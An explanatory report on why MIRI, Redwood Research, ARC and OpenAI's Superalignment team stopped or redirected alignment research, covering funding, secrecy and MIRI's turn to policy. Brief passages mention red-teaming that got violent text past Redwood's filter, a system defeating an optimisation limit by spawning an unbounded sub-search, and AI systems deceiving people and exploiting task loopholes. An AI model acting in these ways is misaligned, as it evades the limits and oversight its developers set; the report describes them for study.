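# Alignment research programmes that were stopped or redirected: MIRI, Redwood Research, ARC and OpenAI's Superalignment team

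## What does it mean for an alignment research programme to stop or change course?

AI alignment researchers try to get AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend, including when a system is more capable than the people supervising it. Three well-known alignment programmes ended between 2020 and 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, gave up on a line of research it had mostly kept private. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, stopped trying to train a text filter that would almost never fail. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dissolved its Superalignment team. A fourth programme, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gradually changed its research question and continues.

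Why a programme stopped matters to anyone deciding what to try next, because a good idea abandoned for lack of money deserves a second attempt, and a flawed one probably doesn't.

### Why the researchers think they have a deadline

Developers shape models like ChatGPT largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they rate well. This works only as far as people can tell good answers from bad ones. The central worry in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) is that humans won't be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so the current method will fail when it matters most. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) makes a related point by comparing training to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever passed on genes, but it produced people who use birth control. Training might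 likewise reward one thing and produce a system that pursues another.

Anyone who accepts this needs a solution before somebody builds such a system, and nobody knows when that will be. MIRI wrote in 2018 that "haste is essential". In autumn 2023 MIRI (2024) polled most of its researchers on when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as a person across most kinds of work. The median answer was 9 years and the mean 14.6, with one outlier at 52. OpenAI wrote in July 2023 that superintelligence, a much higher level of capability, could arrive within the decade, and it gave its new team four years to solve the core technical problems. These forecasters chose the work because the prospect worried them, so their forecasts are probably earlier than those of a broader sample of experts, but they explain how the organisations behaved.

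A researcher who expects AGI in nine years may reasonably abandon an approach that is making progress if the progress is too slow, because no successor would have time to finish the work. A mathematician whose approach yields little in five years has no such deadline and can leave it for a successor to finish.

It is unclear how slow progress must be before a programme should stop. One reader, replying to MIRI's 2024 announcement, objected that conceptual progress often looks like nothing from outside until it arrives all at once, as it did with Einstein and Darwin. The same reader guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever come up with original approaches to alignment, which would make the failures so far weak evidence that the problem is hopeless. The disagreement is about whether a few slow years predict more slow years. A handful of historical examples can't settle that, because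 they are all successes, and people who worked in obscurity and found nothing left fewer records.

### Ending, pivoting and winding down

In this report, a research programme consists of a problem, a proposed approach to it, and the people and money committed to that approach. Any one of these can go while the others stay, so "the programme stopped" can describe quite different events.

Sometimes only a project ends. Redwood's Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), reported in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the filter had fallen well short of its target, but that the team was still excited about adversarial training, the method behind it. Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model fails and then training the model on them. Redwood kept the problem and the method but switched to simpler tasks that a computer could check automatically.

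An organisation pivots when it continues but moves its main effort to a different problem or method. MIRI has done this several times. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, believing that greater intelligence would come with greater morality. It turned to alignment around 2003, after Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, decided that this belief was completely wrong. Later it spent years building a community around the subject, then moved to mathematical research in 2013, to a more software-heavy programme in 2017, and to policy and public communication in 2023.

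Winding down means that an organisation closes a programme or team, whether or not its members continue the work elsewhere. OpenAI wound down its Superalignment team in May 2024. Closing a team is an organisational decision, and outsiders can't learn much from it about the team's ideas, which members can take to another team or employer.

Real cases don't fit neatly into these categories. MIRI's leaders withdrew their main effort from the 2017 programme in December 2020, but some staff kept trying to rescue it, and MIRI still gave it small-scale support in 2021 and 2022. MIRI pivoted to policy only after that. ARC's case has no end date.

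### The four organisations

MIRI aimed its research at what it calls deconfusion, which means making a topic clear enough that people can think about it without talking nonsense. It paid little attention to improving existing AI products. In 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research, under which results stay internal unless someone decides to release them. The policy covered most of the 2017 programme, which sought new foundations for machine learning.

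Redwood Research described itself in October 2021 as an applied alignment research lab with ten staff, led by Nate Thomas, Buck Shlegeris and Bill Zito. In its first big project, the team tried to build a filter that would block every story continuation in which someone gets hurt, as practice for building systems that must never cause a catastrophe.

Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, founded ARC in 2021. ARC does theoretical research. It began with "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows about the world, even when a human observer would believe something else. It has since moved towards estimating a network's behaviour from its structure.

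OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. They wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research at roughly human level, and then use many copies of it to align stronger systems.

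In the table, MIRI's headcount comes from MIRI (2019), its spending from MIRI (2025), and its funder's share from MIRI (2020). The sizes for MIRI and Redwood cover all research staff or the whole organisation because neither gave a figure for the project alone.

| Programme | Start | Stop or change | Size | Funder | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's undisclosed research | 2017 | December 2020 | About 20 researchers in early 2020; MIRI spent $7.7M that year | Open Philanthropy, roughly 60% of predicted 2020–2021 budgets | A search for new plans, then policy and communication from 2023 |
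| Redwood's injury filter | August 2021 | By September 2022 | Ten staff in October 2021 | Open Philanthropy, over $9.4M by July 2022; Survival and Flourishing Fund, nearly $1.3M | Adversarial training on simpler tasks |
| ARC's latent-knowledge work | 2021 | Gradual, no single date | A small group of theorists | Donors to a nonprofit | Research on estimating what a network will do, which continues |
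| OpenAI's Superalignment team | July 2023 | May 2024 | About 25 people at the end | OpenAI itself | Both leaders left; OpenAI reassigned the rest |

These organisations are connected. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, was the main funder of both MIRI and Redwood. One of its chief executives, Holden Karnofsky, sat on Redwood's board, and so did Christiano. Shlegeris had worked at MIRI before he helped run Redwood. A shared assumption or blind spot could easily show up in more than one of the four histories.

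### Five causes of stopping

Each of the following could bring a programme to an end:

1. The idea was wrong. The theory behind the line of attack has a flaw, and competent work would not have saved it.
2. The execution was poor. The approach could have worked, but the team chose the wrong task, data, tools or people.
3. The problem was too hard. Nothing was wrong with the idea or the work, but success needed concepts that nobody yet has.
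4. Progress was too slow for the deadline. The work was moving, but its leaders did not expect it to arrive in time.
5. Support was withdrawn. The money, computing power or backing from above went away.

The first four reasons come from Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director (MIRI, 2020). He offered flawed theory, failed implementation and inherent difficulty as possible explanations for the failure of MIRI's project, but could not say which was right. He also said slow progress was part of why he lost hope. The fifth reason, lack of money, did not apply, since MIRI had announced its largest grant to date, about $7.7 million over two years, in April 2020. MIRI also continued to attract funding after it changed direction. According to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave it $10 million, and its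 reserves roughly tripled.

The fifth cause is needed to explain OpenAI's case. OpenAI promised the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, but Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune that the team never got anything close to that share.

Slowness explains why the people in charge stop waiting for results, whereas the other causes on Soares's list, such as a wrong idea, poor execution or a very hard problem, explain why the results don't come. A programme can therefore be too slow *because* its execution is poor, and someone who reports only that "progress was too slow" leaves out why it was slow, which is what a successor would most like to know.

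A disappointing result does not by itself show why a project fell short. Suppose six people spend eighteen months building a detector for a language model's deliberately false answers. They hope to catch 99 out of 100 such answers in a test but catch 70. Perhaps the idea was wrong, and deliberate falsehood leaves no common trace inside a network. Perhaps the trace exists, but the team trained the detector on examples that were too similar. Perhaps finding the trace requires a far better understanding of neural networks than anyone has. The detector might also have been improving by ten points every six months, which would bring it to its target in about a year and a half, too late for the model's planned release in the spring. If the company halved the team's computing budget in the ninth month, the detector may have needed a larger training run that never happened.

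All of these explanations fit the figure of 70. Choosing between them would take more work, such as collecting more varied examples, or restoring the budget and running the big training job. A team that stops loses its best means of finding out why the work was failing, so most of what anyone knows about the cause is the judgement of people who were there.

### What kind of evidence there is

Almost all the evidence about MIRI comes from its own statements. Its 2020 admission that its main project had largely failed deserves a good deal of trust, since an organisation that depends on donations gains little by announcing this. Its hopeful statements deserve less trust. In December 2019, in an appeal for $1 million in donations, Soares reported that progress was slower than expected but that he believed the work was on a productive track. A year later he had given up on it, though he may well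 have been sincere both times.

The harder problem is that outsiders can't inspect the research. MIRI's 2018 policy document listed among the policy's expected costs that prospective donors would find it harder to judge whether the work was worth supporting. This was already hard before the policy. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), the foundation had strong reservations about MIRI's agenda when it made a smaller grant in 2016, and trouble evaluating the technical quality of the research. So when Soares says he doesn't know which cause was at work, there is no independent examination that could help settle the question.

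Redwood published much more that outsiders can check. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), a paper at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, describes the team's methods and results. In a post that May, Redwood claimed that its training had made the filter more robust against three kinds of attack and called the work progress towards techniques that might reduce the risk of deceptive AI. By September the team had added a note that the post's tone was too positive. dmz explained that a colleague had needed only about 40 minutes to find a blatantly violent passage that the filter let through. The team's public correction of its own claims is a good reason to believe its measurements, but there is less reason to trust its explanation of what went wrong. Ziegler called his ideas about what it would take to succeed "informed speculation", and wrote that the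 team had not demonstrated a negative result, because its own training choices might account for the failure.

ARC's case includes a written critique by a former insider, which the others mostly lack. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is by a theoretical researcher who worked there for a little more than a year and came away sceptical. Such a person knows the work in detail and no longer has to defend it. But this is one person's view, and people who leave a research group are likely to think less of its prospects than people who stay. It is safest to test the critique's technical arguments one at a time against ARC's published theory, where the writer's reasons for leaving don't matter.

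Much of what the public knows about the Superalignment team's computing power comes from unnamed people. Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people who knew about the team, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. His sources agreed that the team got far less computing power than the company had promised. Five said the shortage grew worse after the failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but one said it had been there from the start. They stayed anonymous for fear of losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let the company take back vested equity from former employees who criticised it in public, though Altman said he had not known of the clause and the company had never enforced it.

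Those terms may well have kept other critics quiet, so the small number of public complaints is weak evidence that few people had them. They also mean that readers can't assess the motives of the people who did talk, except for Leike, who wrote under his own name after resigning that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. His account and the agreement among Kahn's sources make the shortage fairly credible. It is less certain that the shortage brought about the team's end, because OpenAI dissolved the team only after both leaders had left, and Kahn gives no figure for the computing power it received.

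## What did MIRI try to build in its undisclosed research, and why did it give up?

MIRI wanted to find a new way of building AI systems whose workings people could understand from the start, before anyone reached AGI by the usual methods. It began this work in 2017 and stopped putting its main effort into it at the end of 2020. MIRI described the research only in general terms, so outsiders know its general aim but very little about what the researchers tried.

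### From agent foundations to a second programme

In 2014 MIRI published its first research agenda, on what it calls agent foundations. Standard mathematical models of decision-making treat an agent somewhat like a chess player, who sits outside the board and sees all of it. A real AI system would be part of the world it acts on, and much smaller than that world. It would have to reason about itself, and some of its parts might work against others. MIRI's mathematicians tried to describe how such a system could reason well. MIRI (2017) listed four problems: making decisions, modelling a world that contains the modeller, preventing a system from creating subprocesses with goals of their own, and delegating work safely to another agent, such as a successor.

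One result, logical induction, is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. AI developers don't use it, and MIRI didn't expect them to. It excited Nate Soares (2018) because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to do this, even in principle. He called this kind of progress deconfusion and compared it to the history of infinity. A ten-year-old who wonders what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity" has a muddled concept of infinity, as did the best mathematicians of 1700. Later mathematicians clarified the concept, and now an ordinary student can learn it. Soares hoped that AGI developers would one day pick up clear concepts of alignment in the same way.

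Agent foundations was hard to speed up because only a rare kind of mathematician could contribute, and the pace of machine learning alarmed many of MIRI's staff. Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, had begun a different line of work around 2015, and by 2017 she, Yudkowsky and Soares had ideas that good software engineers seemed able to help advance. MIRI could also afford to hire them. When it announced the plan in December 2017, it had raised about $3.16 million that year. It added the second programme while continuing agent foundations.

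MIRI also had a strategic reason for the research, because it expected that most routes to AGI would produce systems nobody could align afterwards without delaying for several years. It thought developers would need to be able to say which problem each part of their system was solving, and why the parts were safe together. The leading developers would therefore have to choose an understandable kind of AI early on, so somebody had to find out what such an AI would look like. MIRI warned donors not to expect immediate success, since most things tried in experimental research don't work.

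### Three themes

Soares gave the public three themes and said that MIRI would not release the technical details any time soon.

MIRI's most ambitious line of undisclosed research was a search for new foundations for optimization that could replace gradient descent. In gradient descent, a computer starts with a large set of more or less random numbers, measures how badly they perform on some examples, nudges each number in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The method works on a wide range of tasks, but it leaves developers with millions or billions of numbers and no explanation of what they do. MIRI wanted a method that would be as broadly applicable, for some of the same reasons, but would produce systems people could understand and direct. It didn't have to be as efficient, and Soares admitted that MIRI's methods wouldn't be able to sort cat pictures any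 time soon.

A reader of the announcement objected that any system that can recognise a cat will be complicated, whatever method produced it. Developers could force a network to consist of small reusable parts, each about the size of a human thought, with few connections between them, but the reader doubted that the trained result would make sense to a person. If the reader was right, such systems are hard to understand because of the task itself, and a new method of optimization wouldn't change that. Soares knew that many attempts of this kind are "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed". He believed MIRI's had a chance, but his public case for this was mostly that the work kept opening up new lines of inquiry.

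The second theme was to find parts of thinking that are transparent *as thinking*, meaning that a person could follow them as reasoning. Early AI programs consisted largely of handwritten rules that anyone could read, but they coped badly with messy tasks such as vision. Neural networks handle those tasks well, but nobody can read them. MIRI hoped to find transparent parts without going back to handwritten rules.

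MIRI also planned experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had so far put into software. Soares didn't say which problems, but he told prospective staff that the work might help show whether there is a loophole-free way to limit how much optimization happens inside an optimizer. For example, a system told to spend little effort planning a factory's schedule could obey that limit itself but defeat its purpose by writing a second program that searches without limit.

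### Haskell, proofs and what counted as progress

The researchers built software to test their intuitions, and infrastructure that let them run such tests quickly. They wrote much of it in Haskell, a programming language that gives every piece of a program a type and rejects programs whose pieces don't fit together. In stronger forms of type theory, the mathematics behind this check, a type can express a property, such as that a function always returns a sorted list, and a program that passes the check amounts to a proof that the property holds. One researcher on the programme described the work in 2019 as thinking about various kinds of maths and implementing things related to it.

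In 2017 MIRI hired its first engineers, including a mathematician who had worked at Google and the former lead architect of a search start-up. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, joined in 2018. MIRI looked for very strong programmers and didn't require a doctorate or any background in machine learning.

Soares told candidates that they would know where they stood, because a program either passes the compiler's checks or doesn't, and the team either has a proof or doesn't. This feedback shows only whether a program does what its types require, and a program that passes every check can still be irrelevant to alignment.

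On that larger question, MIRI relied on its researchers' sense of whether they were becoming less confused. Soares conceded that outsiders would have to judge this mostly from abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. As an example, in MIRI (2019) he imagined the team realising that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated, which would simplify their frameworks. Mathematicians would recognise this as progress, but it is weaker evidence of progress on alignment, because the problem that unites the three might not be the one that matters.

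Soares mentioned only one specific result in public. As a by-product of his work on the new directions, he found a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which asks how an agent can justify trusting a successor that reasons the same way it does. He said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", and MIRI listed it as forthcoming in its fundraising appeal that winter.

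### The case for secrecy

Soares argued for the nondisclosed-by-default policy at length, and several of his arguments would hold even if the others failed.

Soares worried about helping people build more powerful AI before anyone could align it. An insight might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds to show how large the rounding error could be. Publishing an insight like that would be harmless, because interval arithmetic makes calculations safer but not faster. But an insight might also resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a photograph by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind it would find, so it preferred to wait. Soares granted that the worry matters less if AGI is close, because a new theory would then have little time to influence the field, but he wasn't willing to rely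 on AGI being close.

The policy was also supposed to help people think. Soares reported that researchers who knew their ideas might become public avoided any idea whose consequences they hadn't checked, probably including many that MIRI needed. Researchers said they thought more freely at closed retreats, where everyone agreed to keep the discussions private. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from the impressions of people who already favoured the arrangement, and MIRI reported no comparison of what the open and closed sessions produced.

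Soares thought secrecy would have the minor benefit of saving researchers time spent explaining unfinished work and worrying about how it looked. He pointed to start-ups that develop their products in secret and to scientists who did their early work in isolation.

Soares also thought that outsiders would lose little. He compared MIRI's notes to those of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations on electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could safely skip Faraday's notes and wait for Maxwell's equations. But by Soares's own account, Maxwell found the mathematics by reading Faraday's work, which he could not have done if Faraday had kept his notes private until they were clear.

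Finally, MIRI could still publish private work later, to whomever it chose, but it could not take back work it had published. Soares acknowledged that delay gives others less time to build on the work and more opportunity to duplicate it.

### What the secrecy cost

Soares listed five drawbacks of the policy. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and judge researchers, to help researchers elsewhere, to get useful criticism, and to raise money, and secrecy would create social and practical burdens. He promised to work on the recruitment problem, wasn't very worried about giving researchers elsewhere less help, and expected MIRI to bear the other three in full. Even so, he expected the policy to speed up the research considerably.

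MIRI largely avoided the recruitment problem, at least in numbers. In December 2017 it aimed to hire around ten new research staff in two years. It was up only two after a year, but up eight by December 2019, with a ninth due to start in February, which would bring the research team to 20. MIRI found most of its hires at four-and-a-half-day workshops, where it could get to know people without showing them its research. It ran eight of these in 2019. The figures don't show who turned MIRI down because of its nondisclosure policy, or whether it hired worse people than it would have if it could have worked with them openly first.

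The policy may have cost MIRI some donations. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reports that the campaign raised $601,120, short of its $1 million goal and down from $947,000 in 2018 and $2.5 million in 2017. Several donors said that they disagreed with the policy or couldn't evaluate MIRI without more published research. But MIRI listed seven other possible reasons, including low cryptocurrency prices, a change in US tax law and a lack of gifts above $100,000, and didn't know how much each mattered. The biggest fall came between 2017 and 2018, when cryptocurrency prices also fell, so the policy probably explains only part of the decline.

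The shortfall did little damage, because a large funder's support protected MIRI from the doubts of smaller donors. MIRI had hoped to enter 2020 with 1.25 to 1.5 years of reserves and entered it with 1.2 to 1.4. It received about $6.4 million during 2020, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, and decided not to hold a formal fundraiser that winter. It later planned to hold its first fundraiser since 2019, but found that it had just over two years of reserves (MIRI 2024).

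The effect of secrecy on criticism is harder to measure. Kmett enjoyed working with MIRI and said that Soares gave him a lot of freedom, but he explained that some of his work didn't seem possible in private because he needed much more outside feedback. He did that work in public and helped with the private projects when they came close to his expertise. This suggests that secrecy was a real problem for at least one senior engineer, and that MIRI was flexible enough to let him avoid much of it.

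Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, made a more serious complaint in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). She wrote that staff were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. If this describes the practice accurately, it worked against the main benefit that Soares claimed for secrecy, because researchers can think more freely together only if they can talk to each other.

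Taylor left before the 2018 policy, so her account doesn't show how MIRI applied it. Most of her essay is about the mental health of people in and around MIRI, and critics disputed her account of the causes. Her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), acknowledges that Yudkowsky and others thought she had left out something important enough to make the essay misleading. Their objection was about the causes of her illness, so it gives little reason to doubt what she wrote about the rule against asking.

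MIRI's own description of the policy is much gentler. Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2019 to study how trained systems come to have goals of their own, wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* (2019) that his research would stay public by default and that MIRI had agreed to the exception. Someone at MIRI, probably Soares, replied that if everyone on a project thought their work should obviously be public, it should be, without any bureaucracy, and that the policy was meant to help researchers and relieve the pressure to publish too early. Hubinger's exemption is good evidence that MIRI meant this, but he arrived with his own agenda, and it is less clear how easily someone on the secret projects could have obtained the same permission.

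MIRI's secrecy affected some outside researchers. A doctoral student planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited goals said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had. Another commenter, replying to Hubinger, advised people looking for alignment jobs not to accept secrets lightly, since those who do may find it too much effort to talk to outsiders and can't give the true reasons for their beliefs. Nobody has measured how much work other people duplicated, or how much the social and practical burdens of secrecy slowed MIRI down.

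It is also impossible to tell whether secrecy made the research faster, as Soares predicted. It went more slowly than he expected, but nobody knows how it would have gone in public. Industry made its advances after 2018 with gradient descent and didn't need an alternative from MIRI, which makes it less likely that publication would have done harm by speeding up AI. This remains uncertain because nobody outside MIRI can inspect the ideas it held back.

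### From high hopes to "largely failed"

In 2018 Soares wrote that no one involved expected the research to die soon. Some hoped it would eventually open a way to attack every basic problem in aligning an AGI that performs limited tasks.

His report in December 2019 was more mixed. He felt less confused each week than the week before, and expected results on core alignment problems "reasonably soon". But he was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusions and strengthening his frameworks. MIRI pointed out that such research can go years between sizeable results, and planned to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

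Twelve months later, MIRI published Soares's statement that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) put it more mildly, reporting that MIRI had made less concrete progress than expected and was scaling the work back.

MIRI didn't say what changed its leaders' minds in those twelve months, but it did describe a change in how they worked. When the pandemic began, many of the researchers moved into shared houses in rural areas, where, MIRI said, they got feedback sooner, did more experiments on the most important questions, and changed direction more often as a result. MIRI called leaving the 2017 programme the biggest of these changes in direction. So perhaps the researchers finally ran tests that could show the programme didn't work, and it failed them. It's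 also possible that another year without a major result wore down their confidence.

MIRI's spending grew from roughly $1.9 million in 2017 to about $6 million in 2019. In December 2020 it estimated that year's spending at slightly more than $7.4 million, partly because it moved staff during the pandemic. It expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, when the undisclosed programme was no longer central to its work. These figures cover the whole organisation, and MIRI never said how much went to the undisclosed research.

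### Bad implementation, a hard problem or a flawed theory?

Soares didn't rank his three possible explanations for the failure. But MIRI reported that many of its staff, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, and that someone might rescue the projects by finding and correcting mistakes in the team's approach. The people closest to the work were therefore reluctant to conclude that the idea was wrong, but because they had also thought of it, their reluctance should count for less than a neutral expert's would.

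Some outsiders doubted MIRI's method. One reader with long experience near machine learning saw no sign that people at MIRI in the 2010s acquired a deep, hands-on understanding of AI systems. MIRI would have agreed with part of this, as Soares had written that it was "not particularly focused on deep neural networks", but the two sides disagreed about whether this was a mistake. A MIRI employee explained that MIRI trusts careful reasoning from first principles more than most alignment researchers do, partly because it has worked so well in other sciences. A critic answered that insights come much more easily once researchers can try many things quickly and see what happens, and that in AI this takes computing power.

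The failure of the 2017 programme is some evidence for the critic's view. An able, well-funded team tried to work out new foundations with only small-scale experiments, and after three years its leaders lost hope. But three years is short for a search of this kind, as MIRI had said, and the programme would have failed in much the same way if the problem were too hard for anybody.

Soares explained why MIRI stopped the research more clearly than why it failed. He thought the work was too slow for the field's deadline, so MIRI would do better to switch to projects with a real chance of success. But MIRI had no such project, and it was no more optimistic about other people's approaches than before. His argument could still be right. If the old programme needed thirty years and AGI was ten years away, even an unpromising search for something better would be worth more than carrying on. If the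 programme needed only twelve years, the case for stopping would be far weaker, because MIRI would be wasting several years of accumulated understanding. Soares didn't estimate how long success would have taken, so readers have to trust his judgement that it was too long.

### What happened to the people and the research

Some of the programme's staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the 2017 research, and others turned to different experiments. Buck Shlegeris, who had recruited engineers for MIRI and worked on its undisclosed research, later helped run Redwood. Kmett became head of software at Groq, which makes hardware for running AI models.

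MIRI scaled back only its newer research directions, as an employee explained after a reader took the 2020 announcement to mean that it was abandoning its work on the foundations of agency. In the same announcement, MIRI presented two new public frameworks. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth. MIRI also kept most of its other research private, and warned that its published work did not represent the whole.

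MIRI then considered hosting several different approaches, committing to an entirely new one, or using ideas from the 2017 programme in other plans. It spent the next two years looking for a new direction before turning to policy and public communication.

MIRI has apparently never published a technical account of the programme. Outsiders still don't know how its alternative to gradient descent was supposed to work, which alignment problems the team experimented on, or what the experiments showed. The code and Soares's promised paper on tiling agents remain private. In 2018 he defended secrecy partly by arguing that MIRI could release its findings later, but it has not released those from the 2017 research. He may still have a reason for secrecy, since an idea that failed to make AI safer could conceivably help someone make it more powerful. But anyone who now wants to replace gradient descent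 with something more transparent can't find out which approaches MIRI has already tried.

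## Why did MIRI turn from alignment research to policy?

MIRI's leaders came to believe that nobody would solve alignment in time, and that governments were more willing to listen than they had assumed. In 2023 their main aim became persuading the major powers to stop developing AI smarter than people.

### Two years without a plan

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for something better than the 2017 programme. According to MIRI, it kept its agent foundations team at the same size, helped to set up a shared office for Redwood and other organisations, and wrote up its views on the situation. Its spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022, its lowest in any year from 2019 to 2024.

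Outsiders know little about the plans MIRI considered, but it made one public in November 2021, the Visible Thoughts Project. MIRI asked contributors to write long text-adventure stories and to note, at each step, the thoughts behind what the storyteller wrote next. It offered $200,000 in prizes for the first pieces of this dataset, and up to $1 million more to anyone who could produce it on a larger scale. MIRI hoped that a language model trained on these notes would put its own reasoning into words that people could check. But a model's written thoughts need not be what produces its answer.

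In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, Duncan Sabien, an employee, described an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 that involved many people and produced "(essentially) nothing", though he still thought it had been the right bet. He didn't say whether it was the last stage of the 2017 programme or a later project, and his dates fit either.

Meanwhile MIRI's public statements became very bleak. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. On 1 April 2022 he published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He meant that people who expect to fail should still do whatever slightly improves the odds of survival. Because of the date, some readers couldn't tell how seriously to take the post. That June he published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect attempts at alignment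 to fail.

### The argument for a halt

Malo Bourgon, previously MIRI's chief operating officer, took over from Soares as chief executive in 2023, and Soares became president. In January 2024 Bourgon explained the new strategy in a post whose argument has roughly five steps:

1. Developers may well build AI that is smarter than people within a few years.
2. If they do it with anything like today's understanding, they will very likely lose control of it, and humanity will die out.
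3. Alignment researchers are very unlikely to learn enough in time to prevent this.
4. Governments could agree to halt the work until researchers know far more, and the events of 2023 made such an agreement more likely than before.
5. Every other plan MIRI knows of is even less likely to succeed.

Bourgon concluded that MIRI should put policy and communications ahead of research, although he thought that this too would very probably fail.

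His evidence for the fourth step was the public reaction to ChatGPT and to warnings about AI. Yudkowsky's TIME article calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week. The article also prompted worried questions at a White House press briefing (Stewart, 2024, *April 2024 Newsletter*). The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, opened a forum by asking the guests, including Bourgon, how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

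These events show that influential people had begun to listen, but they are much weaker evidence of whether those people would support a halt, since a senator can ask a witness for a probability without committing to any policy. Bourgon conceded that policymakers might not be receptive at first, but argued that early work would still set precedents, which governments could build on if a serious but survivable AI disaster alarmed them. MIRI therefore also asked for an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects if governments later decide to.

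MIRI became less hopeful about research in the same year. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, and made it seem more plausible that someone could build a catastrophically dangerous system with few or no new algorithms.

MIRI doesn't want a permanent ban, and says it would be a tragedy if humanity never built such systems. Soares and Yudkowsky think that people at their present level of intelligence shouldn't attempt alignment at all. They would rather see researchers find ways to enhance human intelligence, for instance by copying minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people this would produce. They want a halt mainly to allow time for that.

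### Does the conclusion follow?

At the end of 2024 MIRI wrote that research had gone far too slowly, both at MIRI and in the wider field. It doesn't claim that the failure of a single programme shows all technical work to be too slow, and one failure couldn't show that. Bourgon complained that most researchers in the field were working on side issues, or on versions of the problem that assume away the hard part.

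That complaint holds only if MIRI is right about what the hard part is. One reader of the update worried that it might not be, and compared MIRI to the physicists of the late nineteenth century who spent decades looking for the ether, the substance that light supposedly travelled through. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never took the last step, because they were too attached to the older notions of space and time. The reader suspected MIRI of a similar attachment and wanted more people to work on alignment from different starting assumptions.

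A MIRI employee acknowledged that much depends on the third step and said they would be much less keen on government intervention without it. The employee also agreed with another reader that if alignment turns out to be easier than MIRI says, people should trust MIRI less on other subjects.

The second step, that misaligned AI will very likely kill everyone, has met the most resistance. When MIRI (2024) published its communications strategy that May, one critic replied that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of extinction this century above 80% if there is no global pause, while the critic put it below 20%. The critic objected that MIRI argues largely by analogy and rarely makes new predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe. A defender answered that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead. Another reader replied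 that anyone who can predict the climate of 2100 can usually also say something about 2040 and 2070.

Sabien thinks some intermediate predictions have come true, because AI systems now deceive people and exploit loopholes in their tasks, as MIRI had long warned. This behaviour is good evidence that training doesn't reliably produce the goals developers want. It is much weaker evidence that a more capable system with the wrong goals would kill everyone, because that depends on how much power the system could get and how it would use it.

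The fifth step compares the overall chances of each plan, but MIRI had to decide where its own staff could make the most difference. A halt could be humanity's best hope and still be a poor choice of work for a group of mathematicians and programmers, if other people are much better at persuading governments.

### The dissent and the Technical Governance Team

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, raised this objection in a footnote to Bourgon's post. She supported a short push on communications and policy, but thought MIRI's strength over the medium to long term was research, and wanted it to hire more people for empirical work. In her view, the world had a bigger shortage of well-grounded technical arguments aimed at government scientists, regulators and AI company leaders than of philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also thought MIRI would achieve more over the next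 one to three years by influencing companies and building a consensus among researchers than by hoping for major regulation.

MIRI took up part of her proposal and in April 2024 announced a Technical Governance Team. The team began with Thiergart and Peter Barnett and aimed to have five to eight members by the end of the year. It works on technical questions that a government would have to answer before it could regulate or halt AI development. For example, countries that signed a treaty limiting large training runs would need to check that none of them was secretly breaking it, so the team studies how to monitor the specialised chips that such runs need.

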